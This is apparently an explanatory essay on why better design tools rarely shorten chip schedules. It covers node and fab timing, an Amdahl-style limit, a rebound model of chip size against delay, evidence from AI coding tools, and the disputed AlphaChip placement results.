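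A late chip sometimes earns nothing. The company that split its microcontroller over two tapeouts to meet a deadline expected the product to bring in $350 million a year, according to McKinsey's *Predictive analytics used to capture a $350M opportunity*. An important customer was choosing parts for its own product, and missing this "design-in window" would have lost the whole sale. The consultants based their forecast of the delay on the company's results in five earlier projects.

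The company had a fixed date and no spare engineers, so its managers had to cut features to keep the date. They compared several smaller versions of the design before settling on the two tapeouts. McKinsey picked the case, so it is weak evidence of how often cutting features saves a schedule.

A company can also give up a planned process node to keep its release date. TSMC's first 3 nm process, N3, started production three to four months later in its cycle than its 5 nm predecessor, N5. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* concluded in October 2021 that N3 would be too late for the 2022 iPhone. The phones still came out in September 2022, and the most advanced models used a processor made on N4, an improved version of N5. Apple moved its best phones to N3 a year later.

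Deadlines are softer when a company designs a chip for its own products. According to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, Elon Musk said in June 2024 that Tesla's AI5 chip would be in cars in the second half of 2025, and in July 2025 he called the design finished. Tesla taped the chip out in April 2026. If volume production starts 12 to 18 months after that, which Electrek considers typical for such a chip, AI5 will be roughly one and a half to two years late. The delay surely hurts Tesla, but Tesla can keep building cars with the previous chip, whereas the microcontroller company's customer would have bought from somebody else.

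### Waiting for a process node

A chip design for a new process node can't get far ahead of the factory's own work on that node. Engineers need the foundry's process design kit, a set of files that describes how its transistors behave and which layouts it can manufacture. Early versions of the kit change as the foundry adjusts the process, and each change may force engineers to redo finished layout. They also need cell libraries and physical IP (blocks with a finished layout) for the new node. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, by Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, points out that these work only with the foundry and node they were made for, so designers have to choose both during the design phase. A physical IP block, such as a high-speed memory connection, needs a new layout for each node, and its designers usually make a test chip to prove that it works. A team that depends on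 the block has to wait for the test result or risk taping out without it.

The foundry also sets the earliest date a project can finish. A foundry normally starts a new process with risk production, in which customers order wafers before the process is fully proven. SemiAnalysis puts this stage about a year before volume production. TSMC plans risk production on A14, the successor to its 2 nm process N2, for 2027 and volume production for 2028. In July 2026 customers were already taping out A14 designs, ahead of schedule. Some of these were probably test chips, but a customer with a finished product design that month would have had to wait about a year and a half for volume production. Finishing the design sooner with better tools would only have lengthened the wait.

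Customers reserve factory capacity long before they tape out. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the capacity and bring it to high volume. He told analysts that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's technology, try it on test chips and plan capacity with the foundry. Some customers pay in advance to secure capacity, and according to SemiAnalysis more of them did so in 2021 than before. A foundry also needs a large first customer to fill a new factory. TSMC set the starting date for N3 together with a customer, presumably Apple, so the launch date of a phone and the starting date of the node probably influenced each other.

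Each new node also makes layout take longer. Ning and colleagues model this work as the number of unique transistors, counting identical cores once, multiplied by the effort per transistor on the chosen node. They say the time and cost grow exponentially with more advanced nodes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Better Choreography Required For Complex Chips*, Michael White of Siemens EDA says that foundries required seven times as many layout checks at 3 nm as at 28 nm. In the same article, Graham Curren, chief executive of the design company Sondrel, recalls doing a chip's physical design in three days at the start of his career. He says the same job now takes 50 to 100 people 18 months, which is 75 to 150 designer-years.

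An old node can therefore be much quicker. Ning and colleagues estimate that re-releasing a chip on an older process cuts time to market by 73 to 116% compared with the most advanced processes. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so these percentages are presumably relative to the shorter time, which would mean the most advanced processes take 1.7 to 2.2 times as long. Their model holds the time for architecture and RTL constant, so the whole difference comes from layout, fabrication and packaging.

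Meanwhile, new nodes have been arriving more slowly. TSMC used to release a major node about every two years, but SemiAnalysis says N3 broke the pattern. The first N3 wafers shipped about two and a half years after the first N5 wafers. In the second quarter of 2026, more than three years after N3 first shipped, N2 made up only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for N3.

New nodes arrived more slowly, but Apple still needed a new phone processor every year, so between major nodes it used improved versions of the existing node. TSMC now plans such versions in advance. Its A13 node, due in 2029, shrinks A14 layouts to 97% of their length and width, and TSMC has kept the design rules compatible with A14's so that designers can reuse IP blocks. A team working on a refined node can start with a stable design kit and proven blocks, so it is less likely to have to wait for the foundry.

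Other companies skip or postpone a node. When N3 production began, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* predicted that high wafer prices would keep mainstream products on older processes. It also said Nvidia would probably use N3 for its Blackwell processors, but Nvidia announced Blackwell in 2024 on a 4 nm-class process. The slower move to new nodes has therefore loosened one constraint on schedules. That could have made projects shorter, but there are no public figures on whether it did, and a company with a yearly launch date has little reason to finish early.

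### What happens after tapeout

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) told the American government that fabricating a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes. There seems to be no public figure for 2 nm. A chip is built in layers, and the factory prints most of them through a mask, then etches, coats, heats and inspects the wafer before starting the next. EmbeddedRelated, a site for electronics engineers, collected estimates of one to two days per mask layer, which gives a rough check on the association's figures. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2017 that a 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 layers and expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm. At one to two days each, 85 layers take 12 to 24 weeks.

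Newer lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, can print in one step what used to take several, so the number of layers has not kept growing as fast. Even so, SemiAnalysis estimated that fabrication takes about three months on N5 and considerably longer on N3.

Physics explains only part of this time. According to the article on EmbeddedRelated, wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, because the owner needs a queue to keep expensive equipment busy all the time. A factory that ran fewer wafers would finish each one sooner, but its machine costs per wafer would be higher. Leachman said the best factories needed only 0.8 days per layer, which would bring an 85-layer chip down to about ten weeks. Customers can also shorten the wait by paying for priority.

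After fabrication, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, packages them and tests them. ECIA, a trade association for electronic component makers and distributors, says these steps add four to eight weeks. Large AI processors need an extra step called advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia would book the revenue from an order for its H100 processor four to five months after production started. That period covers wafer production, advanced packaging, several rounds of tests, and assembly into modules and then into boards of eight. Nvidia's customers would still have to build and install the servers.

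These figures cover only the time a chip spends in production. EmbeddedRelated distinguishes this cycle time from lead time, which starts when the customer orders and can be much longer if the factory is full. Advanced packaging factories are full now. Wei said in July 2026 that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take some of the work.

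A respin that changes the transistors requires new wafers to go through the whole process again, which takes another 14 to 20 weeks on an advanced node, on top of the time needed to find and correct the fault. A respin that changes only the upper wiring can be quicker, because a company can set aside some of its first wafers before the last metal layers are added, then correct the wiring without making new transistors. The chipmaker Pericom, which stored wafers at this stage to make several products from one wafer, could complete them in as little as five weeks.

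Raising yield (the share of chips that work) and production volume then takes about 24 weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated. New processes can take longer. Electrek reports that AI6, Tesla's planned successor to AI5, slipped by about six months because of poor yields on Samsung's 2 nm process.

### How much can faster design shorten a project?

Suppose that design tools can speed up a fraction *f* of a project, and that they make this part *s* times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so

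speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). This is Amdahl's law, which in computing limits how much parallel processors can speed up a program when parts of it must run in sequence. If half of a project's length is fixed, even instant design can only halve the total.

Applying the formula requires a project's dates, which companies seldom publish. Tesla published them for its first self-driving chip, a 14 nm design with 250 million gates. The table uses the dates in *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, a Perspectives blog post on Tesla's presentation, and counts from February 2016, when Tesla hired the engineer who led the design.

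| Stage | Finished | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | August 2017 | 18 |
| First chips back from the factory | December 2017 | 4 |
| Revision | April 2018 | 4 |
| Qualification for production | July 2018 | 3 |
| Complete software | December 2018 | 5 |
| First cars with the chip | March 2019 | 3 |

Tesla finished the design in 18 months, had a qualified chip after 29 months and had the chip in cars after 37. Getting from the first chips to a qualified part took seven months, though it isn't clear whether "revision" means a corrected design or corrected chips.

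For design time, the limit depends on how much of the work tools can do. In Siemens EDA's latest survey, verification took 49% of project time. If Tesla's project was typical and a tool made verification instant, the 18 months would fall to about nine, a speed-up of 1.96. The real gain would be smaller, because engineers verify parts of a chip while others are still writing the rest. The formula would set no limit on design time only if tools could speed up everything before tapeout (*f* = 1), which is unlikely because people still have to agree on what the chip should do. If those decisions took three of the 18 months, the limit would be a factor of six.

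Generation time has a much lower limit. The next table shows how many months Tesla would have needed with faster tools, and gives the speed-up in brackets.

| Improvement | Design finished | Qualified chip | Chip in cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| Instant verification | 9.2 (1.96) | 20.2 (1.44) | 28.2 (1.31) |
| All design twice as fast | 9 (2.00) | 20 (1.45) | 28 (1.32) |
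| All design ten times as fast | 1.8 (10.00) | 12.8 (2.27) | 20.8 (1.78) |
| Instant design | 0 (no limit) | 11 (2.64) | 19 (1.95) |

Even if design had taken no time, Tesla would have reached a qualified chip only 2.6 times as fast, and cars with the chip about twice as fast. Doubling the speed of design would have saved nine months, but going from twice as fast to ten times as fast would have saved only another 7.2 months.

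The limit can also be written as 1 + design time ÷ fixed time. With Electrek's figure of 12 to 18 months from tapeout to volume production, a project with an 18-month design could speed up by a factor of at most 2 to 2.5. With a three-year design, which is plausible for a large processor, the limit is 3 to 4. Companies with the longest designs therefore have the most to gain from better tools, provided that they don't have to wait for a new node. If volume production starts on a fixed date, faster design lets the team start later or attempt a more ambitious chip, but the chip doesn't come out earlier.

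Tools can also shorten the part of the project that the calculation treats as fixed. If Tesla's revision took four months and better verification had made it unnecessary, only seven months would have remained after tapeout. If design also took no time, the limit for a qualified chip would rise from 2.6 to 4.1. Most projects need at least one respin, so many could save time this way. Tesla also finished its software five months after the chip was qualified. If tools had removed those months along with the design work, the limit for a chip in cars would have risen from 1.95 to 2.6.

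The formula applies to one chip from start to finish. A company can release chips more often by overlapping projects, as Apple does with its yearly processors, as long as the new design doesn't depend on measurements from the old one. A team that wants to test one chip before designing the next has to wait for the factory every time.

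## Why do productivity gains go into larger designs?

Fixed launch dates and months of manufacturing explain why some companies can't finish a chip much sooner, but not why a company free to choose its date would design a chip twice as large when its engineers become twice as productive. Economists have studied a similar choice in energy use, where people often use a machine more when it becomes more efficient.

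### Rebound

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using fuel more economically increases the amount used. An engine that needs less coal makes power cheaper, so its owner finds more uses for that power. *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I* (Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway, 2025) traces the idea back to at least 1838, when Parkes wrote that saving coal tends "to enlarge the field" of the steam engine's operations.

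Interest revived after the oil crises of the 1970s. Brookes and Khazzoom suggested that higher consumption could cancel much of the energy that efficiency saves, while Lovins and Grubb expected the effect to be small. The dispute continues, but most researchers use the same definition:

rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ possible saving

Rebound is the share of a possible saving that people lose by using more when efficiency improves. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kWh a year. A more efficient model could save 10 kWh if its owner changed nothing else, but if the owner responds by using 1 kWh more, the rebound is 10%. At 100%, the owner saves nothing. Above 100%, efficiency raises consumption, as Jevons expected for coal. Economists call this backfire. Gillingham and colleagues found little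 support for it in energy use, though they thought the effects on whole economies were poorly understood.

The possible saving on a chip project is the design time that better tools would save if the same team designed the same chip. In the roadmap's example, doubling productivity could cut a 12-month project to six months. If the company instead spends nine months on a chip 1.5 times as large, it saves three months out of a possible six, so the rebound is 50%.

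The energy literature also distinguishes direct rebound, such as driving further after buying a more efficient car, from indirect rebound, such as spending the fuel savings on a flight. A company that uses better tools to design a larger chip resembles the direct case, and one that moves the spare engineers to another chip resembles the indirect case.

Chip growth alone is not a measure of the rebound, however. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless gain in efficiency from one that comes with other changes to the product, because people may be responding to those changes too. Chip designers usually got better tools and cheaper transistors at about the same time. Some of the growth would have happened with the old tools, as companies hired more engineers to use the new transistors.

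The rebound in use after an efficiency gain isn't necessarily waste. People who run a more efficient air conditioner for longer do so because they prefer a cooler room. Likewise, a company that designs a larger chip probably expects customers to value it more than a smaller one released sooner.

### A model of size against delay

The following model is an illustration made for this reference. It describes a company that can make its chip more valuable by making it larger, but loses value for every week that it spends on the design:

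value = *S*ᵃ × e^(−*dT*)

*T* = *S* ÷ (*P* × *N*)

Here *S* is design size in gates, *T* is design time in weeks, *P* is the number of gates each engineer designs per week, and *N* is the number of engineers. The exponent *a* measures how much a larger design adds to the value, and *d* is the share of value lost per week of delay. If *a* is below 1, each additional gate adds less value than the one before.

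To find the best size, substitute the second equation into the first, take logarithms and set the derivative with respect to *S* to zero:

ln(value) = *a* × ln(*S*) − *d* × *S* ÷ (*P* × *N*)

*a* ÷ *S* = *d* ÷ (*P* × *N*)

best size = *a* × *P* × *N* ÷ *d*

best time = *a* ÷ *d*

The best schedule does not depend on productivity, *P*, or on the size of the team. If better tools double *P*, the company does best by doubling the size of the chip and keeping the same schedule, so the whole gain goes into a larger design (a rebound of 100%).

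With *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 1% a week, the best design time is 50 weeks. At that point, making the chip 1% larger takes another half week. The delay lowers the chip's value by 0.5%, and the additional gates raise it by 0.5%. After productivity doubles, half a week adds twice as many gates, but the chip at 50 weeks is also twice as large, so half a week still makes it 1% larger. The best design time is therefore still 50 weeks.

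A ten-person team at 300,000 gates per designer-year would design about 2.9 million gates in those 50 weeks. At 600,000 gates per designer-year, it would design 5.8 million, and the chip would be worth 41% more. If the team kept the old size and finished in 25 weeks, the value would rise by 28%. Choosing speed would give up only 9% of the larger chip's value, so a modest additional reason to finish early, such as a customer who needs the part by June, could lead the company to choose the shorter schedule.

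The result doesn't depend much on the form of the delay penalty. If a chip's value is *S*ᵃ multiplied by any function *g*(*T*) of time, then

value = (*P* × *N*)ᵃ × *T*ᵃ × *g*(*T*)

Productivity multiplies the value of every schedule by the same factor, so it doesn't change which schedule is best. This holds for the textbook market that grows and then shrinks, and when the chip spends a fixed number of weeks in the factory. It also holds if effort grows faster than size, as it may for verification. If effort is proportional to *S* to the power 1.2, the best time falls to 42 weeks but still doesn't depend on *P*. The result depends on the assumption that making a chip 1% larger always raises its value by the same percentage, however large it already is.

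In energy economics terms, the model assumes that demand for size has an elasticity of −1, so when the time needed per gate halves, the company designs a chip with twice as many gates. Gillingham and colleagues explain that an elasticity of −0.5 would mean a direct rebound of about 50%, at least for small improvements.

### Pollack's rule and the cost of a week

The exponent of 0.5 comes from Pollack's rule, named after Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research labs. The rule is that a processor's performance rises roughly with the square root of its complexity, measured by its area on the same process. Doubling the logic in a core therefore adds about 40% to its performance. In *Thousand Core Chips*, a 2007 conference paper, Shekhar Borkar of Intel plotted performance against area for successive Intel designs and found a slope of about 0.5 on logarithmic scales. According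 to Design & Reuse's *Multicore gives more bang for the buck*, each new Intel architecture since the i386 had taken two to three times the area and delivered 1.4 to 1.7 times the performance, which implies an exponent of about 0.48.

The rule applies to a single core. Borkar estimated that two smaller cores could deliver 70 to 80% more performance, compared with 40% more from one large core. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8, which would raise the best design time to roughly 80 weeks. But engineers design a copied core only once, so the additional gates would take much less design time than the model assumes. The performance gain also shrinks as more cores are added. Borkar calculated that if 6.7% of a program must run in sequence, 16 cores run it only eight times as fast as one core.

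Pollack's rule is also about performance, while the model is about value, so using 0.5 assumes customers pay in proportion to performance. They may pay far more for the fastest chip on the market, or nothing for speed their software can't use.

The 1% a week figure has a weaker basis. In 2001 the working group behind the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors derived it from the trend in clock frequency, the number of ticks per second at which a processor runs, rather than from measured losses due to delay. A gain of 1% a week compounds to 68% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. If competing products improve by only 25% a year, *d* falls to 0.43% a week and the best design time rises to about two and a quarter years.

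Fifty weeks is close to the 12-month design cycle in the 2001 roadmap, but this is weak evidence for the model. The roadmap's cycle was also an assumption, and doubling or halving *d* changes the model's result to 25 or 100 weeks. Tesla's 18-month design would fit if *d* were 0.64%. Yearly product launches would also produce projects of about a year, even if nobody weighed size against delay. The model is useful mainly because it shows that a company can have a good reason to leave its schedule unchanged when its tools improve.

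### When better tools do shorten the schedule

The model also has a more general form:

best time = *ε* ÷ *d*

Here *ε* is the percentage by which value rises when the chip becomes 1% larger. Under Pollack's rule, *ε* is 0.5 for chips of every size. If *ε* falls as chips grow, better tools lead to shorter schedules as well as larger chips.

This happens under Claasen's law of usefulness. In 1998 Theo Claasen of Philips Semiconductors proposed that the usefulness of a technology grows only with the logarithm of its technical capacity. His article is the source that the 2001 roadmap cites for its "Law of Observed Functionality". For a chip, this means that

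value = ln(*S* ÷ *S*₀) × e^(−*dT*)

where *S*₀ is the size below which the chip is useless. Now *ε* equals 1 ÷ ln(*S* ÷ *S*₀), so it falls as the chip grows, but slowly. Suppose today's chip is 7.4 times the minimum useful size, which again makes the best time 50 weeks. If productivity doubles, the best plan is a chip 1.6 times as large in 40 weeks. The company saves ten of the 25 weeks it could have saved, so the rebound is about 60%.

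The value of the logarithm depends on *S*₀. A processor might need millions of gates before it can run an operating system, while a timer needs a few hundred. Two people could therefore both accept Claasen's law and disagree about how much a given chip gains from growing.

A limit on size has a stronger effect. One is the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. Demand can also limit size. For example, a chip that controls a washing machine has a fixed job, and its buyer won't pay for ten times as much logic. Heun and colleagues allow for the same situation in their model of energy use, where people eventually want no more of a service, such as heating, however cheap it becomes. Once a chip has reached its maximum useful size, design time is that size divided by *P* × *N*, so it is inversely proportional to productivity and there is no rebound.

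The table starts every case at 50 weeks and shows the best design time and chip size after productivity rises.

| How value depends on size | Productivity × 2 | Productivity × 10 | Productivity × 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square root (Pollack's rule) | 50 weeks, 2 times the size | 50 weeks, 10 times | 50 weeks, 100 times |
| Logarithm (Claasen's law) | 40 weeks, 1.6 times | 27 weeks, 5.4 times | 18 weeks, 36 times |
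| Square root, up to 4 times today's size | 50 weeks, 2 times | 20 weeks, 4 times | 2 weeks, 4 times |
| No value in a larger chip | 25 weeks, same size | 5 weeks, same size | half a week, same size |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because long tool runs and human decisions would keep schedules from getting that short, but they show how differently the cases respond to the same tools. With a twofold gain, a company that can still enlarge its chip fourfold behaves like one with no size limit. With a tenfold gain, it reaches the limit and cuts its schedule by more than half. Evidence from past, gradual improvements in tools may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a sudden, large one.

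If the productivity gap was real, the limit on logic was far above what companies could design for most of the industry's history. If productivity now rose tenfold in two years while transistor counts kept growing at about 37% a year, the limit would rise only 1.9-fold, and many companies might run out of useful ways to enlarge their designs. They could partly escape the reticle limit by putting several dies in one package, as AMD does with its AI processors. But the model leaves out the cost of silicon. Including it would make very large chips less attractive and shift more of the gain into shorter schedules.

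### What competitors do to the choice

Competition raises the cost of choosing speed when size is worth more. Suppose two companies sell similar chips and share a market according to the value of each chip:

share of company 1 = *V*₁ᵏ ÷ (*V*₁ᵏ + *V*₂ᵏ)

Better tools double both companies' productivity. Company 1 keeps its chip the same size and finishes in 25 weeks, which raises the chip's value by 28%. Company 2 takes 50 weeks to design a chip twice the size, which raises its value by 41%. Their market shares depend on the exponent *k*, which measures how strongly buyers favour the better product. Company 1 gets 48% of the market if *k* is 1, but only 28% if *k* is 10, meaning that most buyers want the best chip.

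Two competing companies would split the market equally if both used better tools to finish sooner, or if both used them to build larger chips. But if both chose to finish sooner, either one could gain share by switching to a larger chip. So both build larger chips, neither gains share, and buyers get better products. Neither company necessarily makes more money, which may be why engineers can feel that every improvement in tools only brings a harder project.

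Competition can also make buyers want larger chips when they would otherwise be satisfied with the current ones. A phone maker may be content with last year's processor until another phone takes better photographs because its chip has a larger image processor. Buyers judge what is good enough by what else they can buy, so when one company enlarges its chip, a larger chip can become worthwhile for its competitors too.

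The pressure doesn't always lead to larger designs. In the model, faster improvement in competing products raises *d* and shortens the best schedule, while the level of productivity doesn't affect the schedule.

### What programmers did with faster tools

Chip companies publish too little data for a direct test of the model, and the public evidence on schedules is consistent with a high rebound but can't establish one. Better data exist for software, where AI tools have recently made programmers much faster at writing code and public records show what happened to the finished products.

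In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, and paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but had been about as active. Because many programmers use AI without leaving a public trace, the researchers used the comparison developer's record from exactly a year earlier.

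In one study, developers using software that completes lines as they type made 40% more commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Adding agents that edit code while the developer watches brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains in finished products were much smaller.

| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
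| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If commits measure the work and each release had needed as many commits as before, the time between releases could have fallen by 64%. Developers released 1.3 times as often, so it fell by about 23%. That is a rebound of about 64%, close to the model's result under Claasen's law. The calculation is rough because only developers who had already published releases count towards the last row, and a commit made by an AI agent may represent less work than one made by a person. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, which could bias the estimate, though Demirer and colleagues found very small effects when they repeated the analysis with two coding tools that don't use AI.

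In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues counted more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Users may not have found the good ones yet, or the additional apps may not be worth much. Either way, developers produced more even where demand didn't rise with supply, so the model's limit on demand may constrain a whole market without restraining individual developers.

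He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software business whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To remove company-wide trends, they also compared these developers with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

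The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. After controlling for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. That estimate is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI give an average effect of 14 to 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level.

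The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points, so developers weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in lines changed per developer came from more pull requests and 30% from larger ones. New features per developer rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, though the researchers classified these by title, and AI tools write titles differently from people.

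AI-written changes took about 22% longer to go from first commit to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The engineers were also active on more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, and a larger share of their activity fell outside normal hours. But management had asked for more merged changes, so the case shows how a company met a target for output and gives little evidence of what it would have done with a target for speed.

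Other studies of GitHub also find more and larger work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that commits made with coding agents are larger than those made by people alone, and that many of them add features or fix bugs. This may partly reflect which tasks people give to agents. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates a much smaller gain, concluding from more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers that AI has raised total quarterly output by 3.6%. It also suggests that programmers who use AI may move more readily into new kinds of software, which would be an indirect rebound.

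### Choice or bottleneck?

None of these studies shows that developers preferred more code to earlier releases. Demirer and colleagues explain their results differently. They argue that AI speeds up writing, but people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. In their model, if the output of one stage rises by a factor *A* while human work at the next stays fixed, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

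[*θ* × *A*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount by hardly any more.

He and colleagues found such a bottleneck at their company. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold over early 2025, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

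If people are waiting for reviewers, faster review should bring earlier releases, but if they are choosing larger products, they will spend the time saved making them larger still. The software data can't yet show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

A bottleneck can't be the whole reason chip schedules didn't get shorter. Verification takes about half of project time, but larger chips need more of it, so a team that verifies a much larger chip in the same time as before could presumably have verified a chip of the old size sooner. The time saved would have been less than the growth in chip size suggests, because some of the schedule doesn't depend on size and companies hired many more verification engineers as their chips grew. But they could have hired those engineers to finish chips of the old size earlier.

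## Do machine-learning layout tools save time or improve the chip?

Another week of layout can nearly always make a chip slightly better. Since 2020 several companies have added machine learning to this work, promising both shorter schedules and better power, performance and area (PPA).

### Layout tools before machine learning

Kahng and colleagues ran the same circuits through four versions of one commercial layout tool and found that the software was already improving. The table gives the average 45 nm result for each older version relative to the 2015 version.

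| Version | Wire | Power | Run time | Computer memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | +13% | +9% | +31% | −40% |
| 2012 | +11% | +6% | +90% | −12% |
| 2014 | +10% | +3% | +3% | −12% |

Power fell by about 1.7% a year. Part of the saving probably came from using up slack, the margin by which signals arrive before their deadline in the clock cycle. Layouts from every version met their timing targets, but those from older versions had more slack left over. Kahng and colleagues suggest that the newer versions used it to reduce power and area.

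The industry wanted this kind of gain. Since 2007 the density of leading processors had grown only 1.6-fold per process node, although manufacturing allowed a doubling. The 2013 roadmap expected design methods to make up a whole node's worth of improvement in server and desktop processors by 2019. But five years of tool development produced a smaller gain than a new node would. By the rule of thumb that a week of design time is worth 1% of performance, a 9% power saving is worth about nine weeks, if a percent of power counts the same as a percent of performance.

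Kahng and colleagues knew of no other long-term comparison. EDA companies test their own releases, but their licences forbid customers from publishing benchmarks. This restriction also makes the later claims about machine learning hard to check.

### How AlphaChip places a block

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known machine-learning layout tool, and its developers wanted to design chips faster. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) wrote that chips take years to design, so engineers have to optimise AI processors for the models of two to five years later. They hoped AI would shorten the design cycle enough for hardware to keep up with new models.

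AlphaChip does one step of layout. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit, as Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells. The positions of the macros largely determine how well the cells and wires fit around them. AlphaChip chooses those positions by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of moves, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time:

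1. The software lays a grid over the block, usually about 30 by 30, and groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
2. A neural network reads the netlist and the layout so far, and assigns a probability to each grid position for the next macro. The software rules out positions that would make part of the grid more than 60% full.
3. The network places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest.
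4. A simpler program arranges the cell clusters around the macros, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
5. The software scores the finished layout, and the training algorithm makes the moves behind high scores more likely.

In the 2020 version, the score was

reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion

The software estimates the length of each connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints. It calculates congestion as the average crowding of wires in the most crowded tenth of the grid. It uses these estimates in place of power and speed because a commercial tool needs many hours to measure the real values for one layout, and the network has to process hundreds of thousands of layouts.

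The user can choose how long to search. A network already trained on other blocks can place the macros of a new one in under a second, and the layout improves if the network trains for a few more hours on that block. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared results after two hours and after longer training, up to 12 hours, and used the longer search for their main claim. A network trained from scratch still produced worse layouts after 24 hours than the pretrained one did after 12.

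### Hours against months

AlphaChip's developers claimed it could match or beat human experts in under six hours. The preprint gave the experts' time as several weeks, but the journal version, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), described floorplanning as requiring "months of intense effort".

The two times cover different work. In those weeks, Google's engineers repeatedly placed the macros and checked the result with a commercial tool. The six hours presumably cover only AlphaChip's search, since a commercial tool still had to place the cells and measure the result.

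AlphaChip was faster than people but slower than RePlAce, an academic placement program that finished in one to 3.5 hours on blocks that took AlphaChip three to six. Google argued that AlphaChip's layouts were better, because RePlAce's missed the limits on timing or congestion for three of the five test blocks. Simulated annealing took 18 hours and produced layouts with 14% more estimated wire than AlphaChip's.

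AlphaChip's layouts were also slightly better than the human ones. Averaged over the five blocks, they had about 2% less wire and used 3% less power, though most of the power saving came from one block. The worst timing violation was smaller on every block, but the sum of all violations was larger on three of them.

Even if the tool did replace weeks of work, the effect on a project's schedule would be limited. If engineers place all the blocks in parallel and this holds up everything else for three weeks, eliminating that delay would shorten an 18-month design by 4%. Eliminating a three-month delay would shorten the same design by 17%, or by 10% if the project took 29 months to reach a qualified chip, as Tesla's did.

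### Attempts to reproduce the result

Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined two evaluations of Google's method and concluded that it lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and took longer to run. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Markov had co-written one of the two evaluations, an unpublished Google study that an internal committee had rejected, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated Google's original paper and in September 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction. That outcome supports the paper's integrity but doesn't show how Google's method compares with other software.

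The other evaluation came from a group at the University of California, San Diego, that includes Kahng, who also has an interest as the senior researcher behind RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had not pre-trained the network, and compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the group had used a twentieth as many computing processes to generate practice layouts, stopped training too early, and tested on old 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing processes.

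The San Diego group then repeated the work with these complaints in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports the new results in a version that passed peer review in December 2025. The group started from Google's pre-trained network, used ten times as many practice processes as before, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7 nm designs. The table shows one test case, a four-core processor on a 45 nm process.

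| Method | Wire | Power | Search time | Processor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 47.8 m | 4,822 mW | 57 hours | about 19,000 |
| AlphaChip, Google's pre-trained network | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 64 hours | about 21,500 |
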